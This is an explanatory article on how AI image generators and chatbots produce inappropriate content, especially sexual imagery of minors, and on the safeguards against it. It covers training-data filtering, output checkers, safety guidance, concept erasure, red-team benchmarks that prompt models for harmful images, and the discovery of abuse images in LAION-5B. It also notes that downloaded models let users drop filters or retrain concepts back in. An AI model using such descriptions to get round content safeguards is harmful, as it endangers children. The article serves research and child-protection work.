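# Inappropriate content in AI image generators and chatbots, and the safeguards against sexual images of minors

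## How image generators and chatbots work, and what counts as inappropriate content

An image generator is an AI model that makes or edits pictures from a written request. A chatbot answers in text, though many can now make pictures too. The companies behind both forbid certain output, mostly sexual, violent or hateful material. Since the first public image generators appeared in 2022, researchers have repeatedly found that image generators produce such material more readily than text chatbots do. The most serious case is sexual imagery of minors, which is illegal in most countries and can harm real children even when AI generates it.

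"Inappropriate content" has no agreed definition. In practice it means whatever a provider's rules prohibit or a study's categories include, so two studies of the same model can report different rates because only one counts artistic nudity.

### How a chatbot writes, and how it learns to refuse

A chatbot runs on a language model, a neural network that takes the text so far and estimates which token (a word or part of a word) is likely to come next. The program picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

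The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a review of research on general-purpose AI, divides the development of such a model into stages. Developers first collect and clean a large body of data. In pre-training, they run billions or trillions of examples through the network to produce a "base model", which has broad knowledge but will continue a harmful text as readily as a harmless one. In post-training, they shape the model's behaviour by training it further on chosen examples and by using reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards the kinds of answer that people prefer and penalises the others. If the people giving feedback prefer a polite refusal to instructions for a crime, the model becomes more likely to refuse such requests. The model produces refusals by the same mechanism as all its other text, so refusing is a learned tendency that an unusual request can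 fail to trigger.

### How an image generator makes a picture

The best-known early generators use a quite different design. *Diffusion Explainer* (Lee, Hoover and colleagues, 2023) presents an interactive guide for non-experts to one of them, Stable Diffusion. Stable Diffusion has three main parts.

1. A text encoder splits the request into tokens and turns them into lists of numbers. These numbers carry information about what the words look like as well as what they mean.
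2. A denoising network starts from random noise, held as a compressed grid of numbers that stands for a picture. At each step it predicts which part of the grid is noise, with the encoded request as a guide, and the program removes some of that noise.
3. A decoder expands the finished grid into a full-resolution picture.

If *z* is the grid at step *t* and *c* is the encoded request, the network computes an estimate ε(*z*, *t*, *c*) of the noise, and the program subtracts a scaled portion of that estimate to get the next *z*. Developers train the network by adding noise to existing pictures and correcting its estimates of that noise. *AI Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Ó Ciardha, Buckley and Portnoff, 2025) puts the number of training images and captions in the billions.

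An image generator's network has no mechanism for refusing requests, so it produces a picture from any text unless a separate filter intervenes, though developers can alter the model so that it depicts some subjects badly. The network also fills in details the request leaves open, such as clothing, pose and age, based on patterns in its training pictures. An innocent request can therefore produce a sexualised image.

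Newer designs combine the three parts. *Single-Transformer Latent Diffusion* (Hsu, Wang and Schwing, 2026) uses one network to compress training pictures, generate new ones and decode them, and *HiDream-O1-Image* (HiDream.ai, 2026) presents a model with no separate text encoder or image decoder. The merger of image generators with chatbots matters more for safety. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), GPT-4o generates images within the chatbot's own model, which does not use diffusion but builds a picture piece by piece, much as it builds a sentence. A chatbot that handles the request can refuse it before drawing anything, which is one of several safeguards in OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for a later image model, ChatGPT Images 2.0.

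### Where a safeguard can sit

How well a safeguard works depends on who runs the model. With a hosted model, users send requests to the provider's computers, and the provider can inspect both the requests and the outputs. Users of an open-weight model download its parameters and run them on their own machines. *Operationalizing NCII and CSAM Law in the Age of AI* (Mai, Heine and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK's AI Security Institute and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, notes that the developer can no longer see how the model is used once it has been downloaded. The developer may know who downloaded it, but cannot enforce any limit on what they do with it.

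There are five places for a safeguard:

```
training data  →  model  →  distribution of the model
                                    ↓
                  request  →  [model runs]  →  finished picture
```

- **Training data.** Developers can remove abuse images, or all sexual images, before training. OpenAI does the former, and in *Combating online child sexual exploitation & abuse* gives the reason: to keep the model from developing the capability in the first place.
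- **The model.** Developers can train it to refuse, or try to erase a concept from it afterwards.
- **Distribution.** Websites that host models can reject or remove those made for abuse, including adapters, the small add-on files that specialise an image model.
- **The request.** A classifier can read the text, and any uploaded photograph, before the model runs.
- **The finished picture.** A second check can block the result before the user sees it. Hash matching, which compares an image's digital fingerprint with those of known abuse images, is of little use here, because a newly generated image has no fingerprint on file, as Safer by Thorn's *What is AI-Generated CSAM?* (2026) points out. (Thorn is a US non-profit that builds child-protection technology.) A classifier has to do the work.

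The last two checks apply only when the provider runs the model, so anyone who runs a downloaded copy can leave them out. Further training can also undo the safeguards inside the model, though Ó Ciardha and colleagues cite research in which models trained on filtered data were harder to alter in this way. This matters because most AI-generated abuse imagery comes from open models, according to *Position* (Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, 2026), a paper by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Thorn on why standard AI safety methods fit child protection badly. Preventing abuse with those models therefore depends on controlling their training data and distribution.

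Hosted services can combine all five. The second key update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes this layering as the common strategy. As a reason for it, the update reports that in tests across AI systems generally, sophisticated attackers with ten attempts still got past safeguards about half the time.

### What counts as child sexual abuse material

Child sexual abuse material (CSAM) means images or video that show sexually explicit conduct involving a person under 18. Investigators and child-protection organisations have dropped the older term "child pornography" because, as Safer by Thorn explains, it implies consent. AI-generated CSAM is CSAM made or altered with AI. It includes images of wholly invented children, existing abuse images that someone has changed, and ordinary photographs of real children that someone has sexualised, for example by "nudifying", which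 means using AI to remove clothing from a photograph.

Laws differ most on images that show no real child. In England and Wales, the Protection of Children Act 1978 covers "pseudo-photographs", which include photorealistic AI images. The Coroners and Justice Act 2009 covers drawings, cartoons and other unrealistic images, and sets a different threshold for what they must show. German law treats lifelike and photographic images alike but criminalises only some acts involving cartoon-like images, according to *Criminal Liability of Generative Artificial Intelligence Providers for User-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (Mojica-Hanke, Goger and colleagues, 2026).

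The US Constitution limits which synthetic images the law can ban. In *Ashcroft v. Free Speech Coalition* (2002), the Supreme Court ruled that free-speech rights protect wholly synthetic images unless they are obscene or show an identifiable real child. Congress responded in 2003 by banning obscene depictions. Obscenity depends on community standards, whether the material is patently offensive and whether the work has serious value. Mai and colleagues observe that no one can judge this from the image alone, and a classifier can't either. In practice, the legal distinction matters less for filtering than in court. Pfefferkorn (2024), in *New Paper on AI-Generated CSAM*, expected platforms to report all such material, whether or not it was constitutionally protected, and to overload the reporting system as a result.

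### Harm to real children

Ó Ciardha and colleagues sort the known and potential harms into seven groups:

- images that depict real children, including survivors of earlier abuse
- grooming, coercion and sexual extortion with fabricated images
- normalisation of child sexual exploitation among users
- a path into offending for people who might otherwise have held back
- adolescents making explicit images of classmates
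- investigators losing time on synthetic images while a real child waits for help
- a commercial market in custom images and specialised models

The evidence for these harms is uneven. Hotlines, police and surveys of young people have documented harm to depicted children, to victims of extortion and to investigations. New images can depict survivors whose abuse ended years ago, and a holiday photograph can be used to victimize a child who was never physically abused. Pfefferkorn and Meinhardt argue in *Direct disclosure has limited impact on AI-generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* that the harm occurs when an image is created, whereas other kinds of synthetic media do harm when someone shares them.

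The claims about normalisation and escalation are harder to establish. They draw largely on studies of people who used CSAM before AI versions were common. One of these, from 2022, found that more frequent users were more likely to seek contact with children, but this association does not show which came first. Some population studies point the other way, linking wider access to pornography with lower rates of sexual offences, but they rely on natural experiments that are also hard to interpret.

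The philosophers Moen and Sterri suggested in 2018, before modern image generators, that sexual material involving no real child might not be inherently harmful and might even divert some people from offending. Ó Ciardha and colleagues reply that this reasoning does not fit current technology. Some models were trained on data that included abuse images, users can tailor output to a particular child, and private, unlimited use is little like the supervised doses of drug-treatment programmes. They leave room for research on some carefully controlled material, distinct from AI-generated CSAM, that neither depicts real children nor derives from images of them. The psychological effect on viewers is disputed, but their case holds up regardless, because AI-generated CSAM also harms the children it depicts and hampers police work.

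### Who may handle the material, and why researchers use stand-ins

The ban that protects children also limits the people who build safeguards. Kale and colleagues describe these limits, mainly from a US perspective.

| | General public | AI developers and providers | Reporting hotlines | Law enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May access CSAM | No | No* | Yes | Yes |
| May access hashes of CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
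| May train a model on CSAM | No | No* | Yes | Yes |
| May generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

*There are narrow exceptions. For example, a company may be able to train a detector on numerical summaries of abuse images found on its own platform.

The content in the bottom row is the hardest to test for, because the usual way to find out whether a model can produce something is to ask it, and here a successful test would be a crime. Hotlines such as the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC) may lawfully hold the material but may not test whether generators can produce it. Police may run such tests, but often lack the money or expertise. England and Wales have enacted a legal defence for approved testers, but it was not yet in operation in November 2026.

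Developers therefore either avoid such tests or use a proxy concept, a harmless stand-in for the illegal content. For instance, research on whether models combine separately learned concepts has used eyeglasses in place of nudity. Other studies use only adult nudity or only non-sexual pictures of children.

A proxy result can make a safeguard look better or worse than it is. Mai and colleagues explain that a model may represent the real content differently from the stand-in, and that offenders may adapt models in ways the experiment does not reproduce. They want authorised bodies to repeat proxy experiments on real material to show how far the stand-ins can be trusted. Until then, a safeguard that works on eyeglasses is only promising.

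### Three meanings of "more"

The statement that one system produces more inappropriate content than another can refer to three different quantities:

- the **fulfilment rate**, the share of harmful requests that the system carries out
- the **accident rate**, the share of ordinary requests that yield something inappropriate anyway
- the **volume**, the total number of inappropriate items that come out

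The first two determine the third:

volume = (harmful requests × fulfilment rate) + (ordinary requests × accident rate)

The fulfilment rate and the accident rate can diverge because different safeguards affect them. A model trained on unfiltered pictures but protected by a strict filter on requests has a low fulfilment rate, but its accident rate may still be high because the filter doesn't block innocent requests. A model trained without sexual images and run without any filter may seldom produce nudity by accident but still draw violent or hateful scenes on request.

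The number of inappropriate images a service produces also depends on its scale. OpenAI reported more than 3 billion images a week from its image models, according to *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Images 2.5 with faster generation and precise editing* (2026). Suppose, purely for illustration, that a service of that size receives 30,000 harmful requests a week and fulfils 1% of them, and that one ordinary request in a million produces an inappropriate image by accident. It would produce 300 inappropriate images on request and about 3,000 by accident. Suppose also that a small service receives a million requests a week, of which 1,000 are harmful. If it fulfils half of those, and one ordinary request in 100,000 goes wrong, it would produce about 510 inappropriate images. The small service would fulfil harmful requests at fifty times the large one's rate and have ten times its accident rate, but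 the large service would still produce more than six times as many inappropriate images.

Published test results often give the number of harmful outputs without the number of attempts. *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* (2026), from the industry group Tech Coalition, warns against reading much into such a figure, because 500 harmful outputs are half of 1,000 attempts but 0.005% of 10 million. Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail, so a rising count may reflect better testers rather than a worse model. The outputs that testers provoke are also distinct from those that users encounter.

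The number of inappropriate images made with open-weight models is unknown because no provider sees the requests, and people who share the images rarely disclose which model they used. Researchers can count downloads or publicly posted examples, but neither count shows how many images people make at home.

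## 2022 to 2023: the first public image generators and their filters

Two image generators reached the general public in the summer of 2022. OpenAI kept its model, DALL-E 2, on its own computers, while the start-up Stability AI let anyone download Stable Diffusion.

OpenAI released DALL·E 2 to a limited group of trusted users in April 2022 and opened a larger trial in July. According to OpenAI's *DALL·E 2*, the company removed the most explicit images from the training data, filtered written requests and uploaded pictures, and used both automated and human monitoring. *DALL·E 2 research preview update* (Jang, 2022) reported in May that users had made more than 3 million images and that OpenAI had flagged fewer than 0.05% of those downloaded or shared publicly. Reviewers confirmed about 30% of the flags, or no more than 15 violations per 100,000 downloaded or shared images. This figure covers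 only the violations that OpenAI noticed in a small invited group.

Stability AI first gave Stable Diffusion to just over a thousand researchers, in August 2022. ETCentric's *Stability AI Releases Stable Diffusion Text-to-Image Generator* (2022) noted that the model lacked the filters that stopped DALL-E 2 from producing images of public figures and highly toxic content. On 22 August, the company published the code and the parameters under an open licence. Most newer home computers could run the model, according to Open Future's *Stable Diffusion text to image generator released under an open license* (2022).

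The two models also learned from different data. Stable Diffusion's developers used parts of LAION-5B, a collection of billions of captioned web pictures. Its compilers had labelled potentially inappropriate images but left them in, partly so that researchers could study them, and advised against using the collection in deployed systems without careful investigation. *Safe Latent Diffusion* (Schramowski, Brack and colleagues, 2022) reports that Stable Diffusion's developers also chose to keep the labelled images. The developers' documentation, CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, warned that the data contained adult material and was "not fit for product use" without additional safety mechanisms. The child abuse images in LAION-5B came to light only in December 2023.

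OpenAI trained its chatbot ChatGPT with human feedback to decline harmful requests before releasing it in November 2022. DALL-E 2 and Stable Diffusion were not trained this way, so any protection had to come from their training data or from separate filters.

OpenAI combined the two approaches in October 2023, when it put DALL-E 3 inside ChatGPT. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* explains that the language model GPT-4 talked to the user and wrote the image model's prompts. This meant that the chatbot could refuse a request, as it had been trained to do, before anything reached the image generator.

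### The checker that came with Stable Diffusion

The public version of Stable Diffusion did include one safeguard, a program that examines each finished picture. It converts the picture into an embedding, a list of numbers that describes the content, so that pictures of similar things get similar lists. It then compares this embedding with stored embeddings of forbidden concepts. If *u* is the picture's embedding and *c* is that of a concept, their cosine similarity is:

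similarity(*u*, *c*) = (*u* · *c*) / (|*u*| × |*c*|)

The top of the fraction multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. The bottom divides by the lengths of the lists, so only their direction matters. Two lists that point the same way score 1, and unrelated ones score close to 0. If the similarity to any concept exceeds that concept's threshold, the program withholds the picture. The user gets a black image instead, as the engineer Boykis (2022) described.

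Suppose embeddings had only two numbers, a forbidden concept had the embedding (4, 3), and its threshold was 0.9. A picture with the embedding (3, 4) would score (3×4 + 4×3) / (5×5) = 0.96, and the checker would block it. A picture with the embedding (0, 5) would score 15/25 = 0.60 and pass. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would block both, which is right if the second picture is explicit but wrong if it shows a family on a beach.

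The developers set each threshold by hand and hid the list of concepts to make the filter harder to reverse-engineer, according to Hugging Face's *Stable Diffusion v1-5 Model Card*. (Hugging Face is a platform for sharing AI models.)

The checker was not very accurate. *Unsafe Diffusion* (Qu, Shen and colleagues, 2023) tested it on generated images that the team had labelled by hand. Of the images it flagged, 59% were unsafe (its precision), and it flagged 52% of the unsafe images (its recall). The recall was probably low partly because the team also counted hateful and political images as unsafe, while the developers had designed the checker for content that is "not safe for work". That doesn't explain the false alarms. The supplement to *Safe Latent Diffusion* (2023) also mentions a high false positive rate. The paper describes the checker as unsuitable for measuring its results but good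 enough to warn users and hold back doubtful pictures.

The checker was optional, which mattered more than its accuracy. Anyone who downloads the model can leave the checker out, and so can a company that builds a service on the model. In 2022, Schramowski and colleagues found a public website that returned images the checker would have withheld, apparently without any restriction.

### Early measurements

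Qu and colleagues compared four openly available generators. They collected 1,434 requests from four sources and generated three images per request with each model, for a total of 17,208. They counted an image as unsafe if it was sexually explicit, violent, disturbing, hateful or political. The team labelled 800 images by hand, trained a classifier on part of them and used it to classify the rest.

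| Source of the requests | Number of requests | Unsafe images, Stable Diffusion | Unsafe images, average of four models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic posts from a message board | 500 | 18.13% | 15.83% |
| Users' requests from an online image gallery, found with unsafe keywords | 404 | 39.27% | 27.72% |
| Requests written by the team to provoke unsafe images | 30 | 68.89% | 50.56% |
| Ordinary photo captions | 500 | 0.27% | 0.50% |
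| All requests | 1,434 | 18.92% | 14.56% |

The overall figures depend on the mix of requests, because more than a third were harmless captions. Without the captions, Stable Diffusion's rate rises from about 19% to about 29%.

The row for ordinary captions shows how often unsafe images appeared by accident. The classifier flagged about 30 of the 6,000 images made from these captions, and when the team looked through the flagged images, they found that some were unsafe. For instance, a caption about a sleeping teddy bear led to a sexually explicit picture.

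The study's lowest overall rate, 7.16%, was for a model labeled "DALL·E 2". OpenAI had not released DALL-E 2, so the team tested an open replica that other developers had trained on unfiltered web data. The figure therefore doesn't measure how well OpenAI's filters worked. The replica's pictures also matched the harmful requests less closely than the other three models' pictures did, so its rate may be low partly because it was worse at drawing what the text described.

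The share of images counted as unsafe also depends on how "unsafe" is defined. Political images were the largest category for Stable Diffusion, at 5.83% of its output, ahead of sexually explicit images at 4.65%, but many people would not call a satirical picture of a politician unsafe.

Qu and colleagues name unfiltered training data as the root cause. They estimated that between 3.46% and 5.80% of the training images were unsafe by their definition. Their data do not show that more unsafe training images lead to more unsafe output, though a model probably could not draw explicit images well without having learned from some. Across the four models, the correlation was slightly negative, and the model with the smallest share of hateful training images produced the most hateful pictures. Four models are too few to settle the question, and they also differed in design and in how well they followed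 requests.

To collect requests that real people had typed, Schramowski and colleagues searched a public gallery of Stable Diffusion images with 26 keywords covering hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. The 4,703 requests they found, known as I2P (Inappropriate Image Prompts), became a standard test set. They generated ten images for each request with Stable Diffusion 1.4, and two classifiers flagged 39% of the images as inappropriate. The rate ranged from 34% for harassment and illegal activity to 52% for shocking images, with sexual content at 35%.

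One of the classifiers was cautious, and the team estimated its false alarm rate at roughly 9%. If the classifiers missed nothing, the true share would be closer to a third than to 39%.

A standard text classifier rated only 1.5% of the I2P requests as toxic. Most of the inappropriate images came from wording that looked harmless, so a filter that checks for bad words would have stopped few of them.

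The same team showed how the training data could cause this. They searched it for the 100 pictures closest to a neutral phrase about Japanese people's bodies, and 90% contained explicit nudity, compared with an average of 22% across 50 countries. They then had Stable Diffusion generate pictures from the same phrase, changing only the country. On average, 35% of the images showed exposed genitals, and for Japan the figure was over 75%. The model had learned from the web to associate Japanese people with pornography, and it reproduced that association even when the prompt was not sexual.

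By 2024 there were many more open models, and many people were using versions that hobbyists had trained further. In *When Image Generation Goes Wrong*, Schneider and Hagendorff (2024) tested ten Stable Diffusion models, the five most downloaded from each of two large model-sharing sites. They wrote 50 requests for nudity, sexual acts, several kinds of violence and compromising pictures of public figures, and generated 24,000 images. No model refused any request. On average, a commercial classifier rated 35.5% of the images safe, from 18% for the worst model to 55% for Stable Diffusion 3, the newest.

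The "safe" images came from models trying and failing to draw what the text described, not from refusals. More than half of the pictures of naked men, for example, showed them only from the waist up. The images of public figures were mostly harmless because the faces were unrecognisable or the scenes unconvincing, but this protection disappears as models improve.

### One model, four scores

Later benchmarks cover more kinds of content and more models. In *T2ISafety*, Li, Shi and colleagues (2025) used 1,787 requests for sexual, hateful, humiliating, violent, illegal or disturbing images. They trained their own classifier on 68,000 hand-labelled pictures.

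For *T2I-RiskyPrompt*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues assembled 6,432 requests in 14 categories, including company logos, cartoon characters and political figures. They rewrote the requests to state the forbidden content clearly, tried them on two recent models and threw out any that failed to produce it. In the test itself, each model drew two pictures per request, and the request counted as successful if either showed the forbidden content.

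All these teams tested Stable Diffusion 1.4, and the table compares four of their overall scores.

| Study | What the percentage measures | Stable Diffusion 1.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Qu and colleagues | Unsafe images, with harmless captions among the requests | 19% |
| Schramowski and colleagues | Inappropriate images, from real users' requests | 39% |
| Li and colleagues | Unsafe images, averaged over six kinds of harm | 43% |
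| Zhang and colleagues | Requests that produced at least one risky image in two attempts | 79% |

The model is the same in the first row and the last, but the requests, definitions and counting rules differ. The counting rule in the last row alone makes a large difference. If the two attempts were independent, a success rate of 79% per request would mean that about 54% of individual images were risky. Comparing percentages from different studies therefore means little, though comparisons between models within one study are more useful.

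Even those comparisons give conflicting results on whether newer models are safer. Li and colleagues found that 17% of the images from Stable Diffusion XL, a 2023 model, were unsafe, compared with 40% for the later Stable Diffusion 3, which was only slightly lower than the figure for version 1.4. They concluded that a newer version is not reliably safer. They also tested three research models that use a single network to interpret and generate images, and between 37% and 64% of the images these produced were unsafe. Combining the two abilities evidently does not make a model refuse requests as a commercial chatbot does.

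Zhang and colleagues found that the more capable models tended to be riskier, with Stable Diffusion 3 the worst of eight at 92%. The ranking is somewhat unfair to that model, because it was one of the two that the team had used to choose the requests, so it was tested on requests it had already fulfilled.

From version 1.4 to version 3, the success rate for explicit pornography fell from 98% to 83%, but it rose from 85% to 95% for scenes with weapons and fighting and from 74% to 98% for logos. Better models can draw lettering and complicated scenes that version 1.4 garbled. The developers seem to have worked only on pornography, and Zhang and colleagues read the results the same way. That would fit Schneider and Hagendorff's finding that Stable Diffusion 3 was the safest of their ten models, since most of their general requests were sexual.

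Zhang and colleagues also added several simple filters to version 1.4. One of these, a keyword list, cut the overall success rate from 79% to 12%. This result differs from the I2P result because Zhang and colleagues had rewritten their requests to be explicit and had built the keyword list for these very categories, while most I2P requests never mention what they produce. A keyword list works much better against people who spell out what they want than against vague requests and accidents.

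An image classifier designed to detect sexual content cut explicit pornography from 98% to 17%, but scenes with weapons only from 85% to 82%. With all the filters combined, 9% of requests still succeeded.

### The first data filters

Developers had tried to address the problem in the training data before either public release. In December 2021 OpenAI published a research model called GLIDE. OpenAI had removed all the training images it could identify as containing people before training the released version (*GLIDE*, 2021). Many harmful uses of an image generator involve people, and a model trained on very few images of them will draw them badly.

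This works, but few products could adopt it, since most users want pictures with people in them. The developers also found that the filtered model kept the biases in its data and may have amplified them. Because users could combine a released model with other public software, the developers checked whether a second component they were releasing would improve pictures of people or violence. They found no significant gain over the components already available.

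For DALL-E 2 the company chose a narrower filter that removed sexual and graphically violent images and kept ordinary people. OpenAI's *DALL·E 2 pre-training mitigations* describes how the developers built it:

1. They wrote a definition for each category and collected a few hundred examples that fitted it and a few hundred that did not.
2. They trained a classifier on these, and human labellers corrected the images that it had wrongly flagged.
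3. To find the images it had missed, they looked for pictures similar to its known mistakes and had people label those too.
4. They ran the finished classifier over the whole collection, with a threshold so strict that it would rather discard a harmless picture than keep a harmful one.

The threshold was strict because making a model forget something is much harder than teaching it more later. The filter removed about 5% of the data, and most of what it removed did not break OpenAI's rules.

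To test the filter, OpenAI trained two copies of GLIDE with identical settings, one on the full data and one on the filtered data. Because only the data differed, this test isolates the filter's effect better than a comparison between different products could. The filtered copy generally produced less explicit and less graphic content when testers asked for it. OpenAI gave no percentage, so the size of the effect is unknown.

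The filter also cut captions containing the word "woman" by 14% but those containing "man" by only 6%, probably because women appear in sexualised contexts more often on the web. When the developers asked the model trained on the filtered pictures for a chief executive, it drew almost only men. They corrected for this by giving more weight in training to the kinds of picture that the filter had thinned out. A picture that was four times as likely to come from the unfiltered collection as from the filtered one counted four times. This reduced the change for both words to about 1%.

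Stability AI began filtering its training data with Stable Diffusion 2, released in November 2022, leaving out images that scored as sexually explicit. Schramowski and colleagues repeated their 50-country test on version 2.0. Nudity and the bias towards certain nationalities had decreased but not disappeared, and version 1.4 showed less of both when used with the team's own method, safety guidance. One possible reason they persisted is that the text encoder had already been trained on other data, which the filter did not cover.

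Li and colleagues measured a smaller improvement on their broader test. They found that 41% of version 2.1's images were unsafe, compared with 43% for version 1.4 and 47% for version 1.5. This is weak evidence against data filtering, because the average covers six kinds of harm and the filter addressed only one. Version 2 also had a new text encoder, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the data.

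Many users never switched to version 2 of Stable Diffusion. The five most downloaded Stable Diffusion models that Schneider and Hagendorff found on Hugging Face in June 2024 included versions 1.4 and 1.5 but no release of version 2. Several reasons are likely, though download counts do not record them. Some people wanted sexual images. Version 2 also had a new text encoder, so familiar prompts produced different pictures, and add-ons made for the old version did not work with the new one. Strict nudity filters also tend to remove harmless pictures of people from the training data, as OpenAI's did, which leaves a model with fewer examples of the human body.

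Stability AI could do little about any of this. A company that hosts its model can replace it for every user at once, but people already had the old Stable Diffusion on their computers. Schneider and Hagendorff noted that the original download page for version 1.5 was gone by the time they published, but this had no effect on existing copies.

### Steering a model away from a concept, or erasing it

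Retraining a model on cleaner data is expensive, so researchers looked for ways to correct models that were already trained. Schramowski and colleagues proposed safety guidance, which changes how a model generates images without changing the model itself.

At each step the program makes two estimates of the noise, one without any request, ε(*z*, *t*), and one with the user's request, ε(*z*, *t*, *c*). The difference between them is the direction in which the request pulls the picture, and ordinary guidance exaggerates that pull by a factor *s*. Safety guidance adds a third estimate, ε(*z*, *t*, *k*), for a written description *k* of everything unwanted, and subtracts its pull:

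```
ordinary:  ε(z,t) + s × [ε(z,t,c) − ε(z,t)]
guided:    ε(z,t) + s × [ε(z,t,c) − ε(z,t) − μ × (ε(z,t,k) − ε(z,t))]
```

The factor μ is zero in the parts of the picture where the request does not lead towards the unwanted content, so those parts change little. Where it does, the effects of the request and the unwanted concept largely cancel. If the request would move one number by 5, the unwanted concept would move it by 4, and μ is 1, the number moves by only 1.

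On the I2P requests, the weakest of four settings reduced the share of inappropriate images from 39% to 29%, and the strongest reduced it to 9%. Sexual images fell from 35% to 6%. Many of the remaining 9% were probably false alarms by the classifier. Picture quality did not seem to suffer. In about 63% of comparisons, people rated the guided picture as good as the original or better.

Safety guidance works only if the model has learned what the unwanted content looks like. Schramowski and colleagues therefore advised against removing all such content from training data. Their own experiment weakens this advice, because combining filtered training data with safety guidance in Stable Diffusion 2.0 worked better than either method alone. The advice cannot apply to child abuse images, because developers are not allowed to train a generator on them.

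Concept erasure changes a model's parameters so that the model no longer links a word to the matching images. Some methods directly calculate an edit to the parameters that connect the request to the image. Others train the model further until a request for the concept produces something neutral.

Both later benchmarks tested safety guidance and erasure on early versions of Stable Diffusion. The three methods they have in common are safety guidance, a direct edit called UCE and a further-training method called MACE.

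| Method | Unsafe images from sexual requests (Li and colleagues) | Pornographic requests that succeeded in two attempts (Zhang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 98% |
| Safety guidance | 18% | 87% |
| UCE | 23% | 62% |
| MACE | 10% | 19% |

Safety guidance looks strong in one column and weak in the other. The counting rule explains only part of the gap, since 87% in two independent attempts would still mean about 65% of single images. The rest probably comes from the requests. Zhang and colleagues used only requests that explicitly name the forbidden content and had already worked on other models, and safety guidance steers the model too gently to do much against them. It seems best suited to preventing inappropriate images that the user didn't ask for, and it is much less useful against someone who is asking for pornography.

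MACE held up in both tests, but Zhang and colleagues found that it lowered the model's score on a standard measure of how well pictures match their descriptions, from 31.0 to 25.1. TRCE, which also trains the model further, cut the success rate of pornographic requests to 3% and kept the score at 30.5, but 40% of requests for images of illegal activities still succeeded. None of the nine methods the team tested did well on every kind of content, and two ruined the model when applied to copyrighted or political images.

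In the tests by Li and colleagues, every method reduced all six kinds of unsafe content, but unevenly. With an erasure method called ESD, the share of unsafe images fell from 61% to 27% for sexual requests, but only from 57% to 54% for violent ones.

For open-weight models, erasure is harder to undo than safety guidance. Guidance is part of the program that runs the model, so anyone who downloads the model can leave it out, as they can the output checker. Erasure changes the model itself, so it remains in downloaded copies unless someone trains the concept back in.

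## December 2023: child abuse images found in training data

In December 2023, David Thiel of the Stanford Internet Observatory, a research group that studied the misuse of technology, showed that the LAION-5B collection contained links to sexual abuse images of real children. Stable Diffusion's developers had trained their model on parts of this collection. In *Identifying and Eliminating CSAM in Generative ML Training Data and Models*, Thiel (2023) tried to measure how large a role such images might have played in training.

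### A list of five billion links

LAION (Large-scale Artificial Intelligence Open Network) is a German non-profit that compiles data for AI research. Its LAION-5B dataset was a list of links to pictures on the public web and did not contain the pictures themselves. According to LAION (2023), the list had more than 5.85 billion entries. Each entry also had a caption and automatic estimates, such as how likely the picture was to be sexual. To train a model on the dataset, developers ran a program that downloaded the pictures from their original websites.

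LAION collected image links and their "alt text" from Common Crawl, a free archive of the web. Alt text is the description that a website attaches to a picture for people who can't see it. LAION then discarded mismatched pairs using CLIP, a model that measures how well a picture and a text fit together, as Thiel explains in a quote in IT World Canada.

Like Stable Diffusion, the image generator Midjourney drew on LAION's data, according to ABC News' *Child abuse images removed from AI image-generator training source, researchers say*. Google trained its first Imagen research model partly on LAION-400M, an earlier and smaller collection. Google told 404 Media that it had never released that model and that later versions did not use LAION's data (*Largest Dataset Powering AI Images Removed After Discovery of Child Sexual Abuse*, 2023).

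LAION had tried to remove illegal images before publishing the list, using an AI model to check the pictures against a set of keywords. Interviewed in *Exposing the Rotten Reality of AI Training Data* (Hendrix, 2023), Thiel said that some of the keywords made little sense. "Underage", for instance, is a legal category that an image model has not learned to recognise. Thiel thought LAION could have removed every abuse image already known to hotlines if it had worked with a child-safety organisation. LAION's lead engineer had conceded in a public chat in 2021 that some illegal images might have been missed.

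### Exact and perceptual fingerprints

Thiel mainly used hash matching. A hash is a short code that a program computes from a picture, and the search compares these codes with lists of hashes from known abuse images. Hotlines compile the lists, so the person running the search doesn't have to look at any pictures.

An exact (cryptographic) fingerprint, such as MD5 or SHA, changes completely if even one bit of the file changes. If a website shrinks a picture when a user uploads it, the new file's fingerprint therefore no longer matches the original's, even though the picture looks the same.

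A perceptual fingerprint, such as one made by Microsoft's PhotoDNA, depends on what the picture looks like, so similar pictures get similar fingerprints. The program measures the distance between two fingerprints and reports a match if the distance is below a threshold.

A much simplified fingerprint could record only the brightness of a picture's four quarters. Suppose a known image has the fingerprint (10, 40, 80, 20) and a compressed copy has (11, 39, 80, 21). Adding up the differences gives a distance of 1 + 1 + 0 + 1 = 3. An unrelated picture with the fingerprint (60, 5, 30, 90) is at a distance of 50 + 35 + 50 + 70 = 205. With a threshold of 10, only the copy counts as a match. A higher threshold catches more heavily altered copies but produces more false matches.

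Neither kind of fingerprint can find a new photograph of abuse or a newly generated image if it doesn't match a picture on the list. A classifier can flag both, but it makes mistakes, so someone has to check the results.

### How Thiel searched the collection

Thiel's team began in about September 2023, after a tip from the AI researcher Alex Champandard. They could not legally go looking for abuse images themselves. They also could not check everything, because the PhotoDNA service accepted only about five links a second. At that rate the whole collection would have taken some 37 years. The search went as follows:

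1. **Selection.** The team picked the entries most likely to be abuse images, based on their captions and on LAION's own estimates of sexual content.
2. **Perceptual matching.** They sent the links to PhotoDNA. The service fetched each picture and compared its fingerprint with those of known abuse images.
3. **Outside confirmation.** They passed the links that matched to the Canadian Centre for Child Protection (C3P), whose staff may view such material. The staff threw out false matches, sorted the rest by type of abuse and marked the cases in which they could not tell the person's age.
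4. **Similar pictures.** The team used the embeddings of the confirmed images to find entries with similar content. This produced hundreds of thousands of new candidates, which they also sent to PhotoDNA.
5. **A classifier.** Thorn's classifier scored candidates that had not matched any known image, and the team sent the links with the highest scores to C3P.
6. **Exact matching.** The US hotline NCMEC supplied exact fingerprints of known abuse images, and the team compared them with fingerprints stored in LAION's data. This step did not require the picture to be online still.

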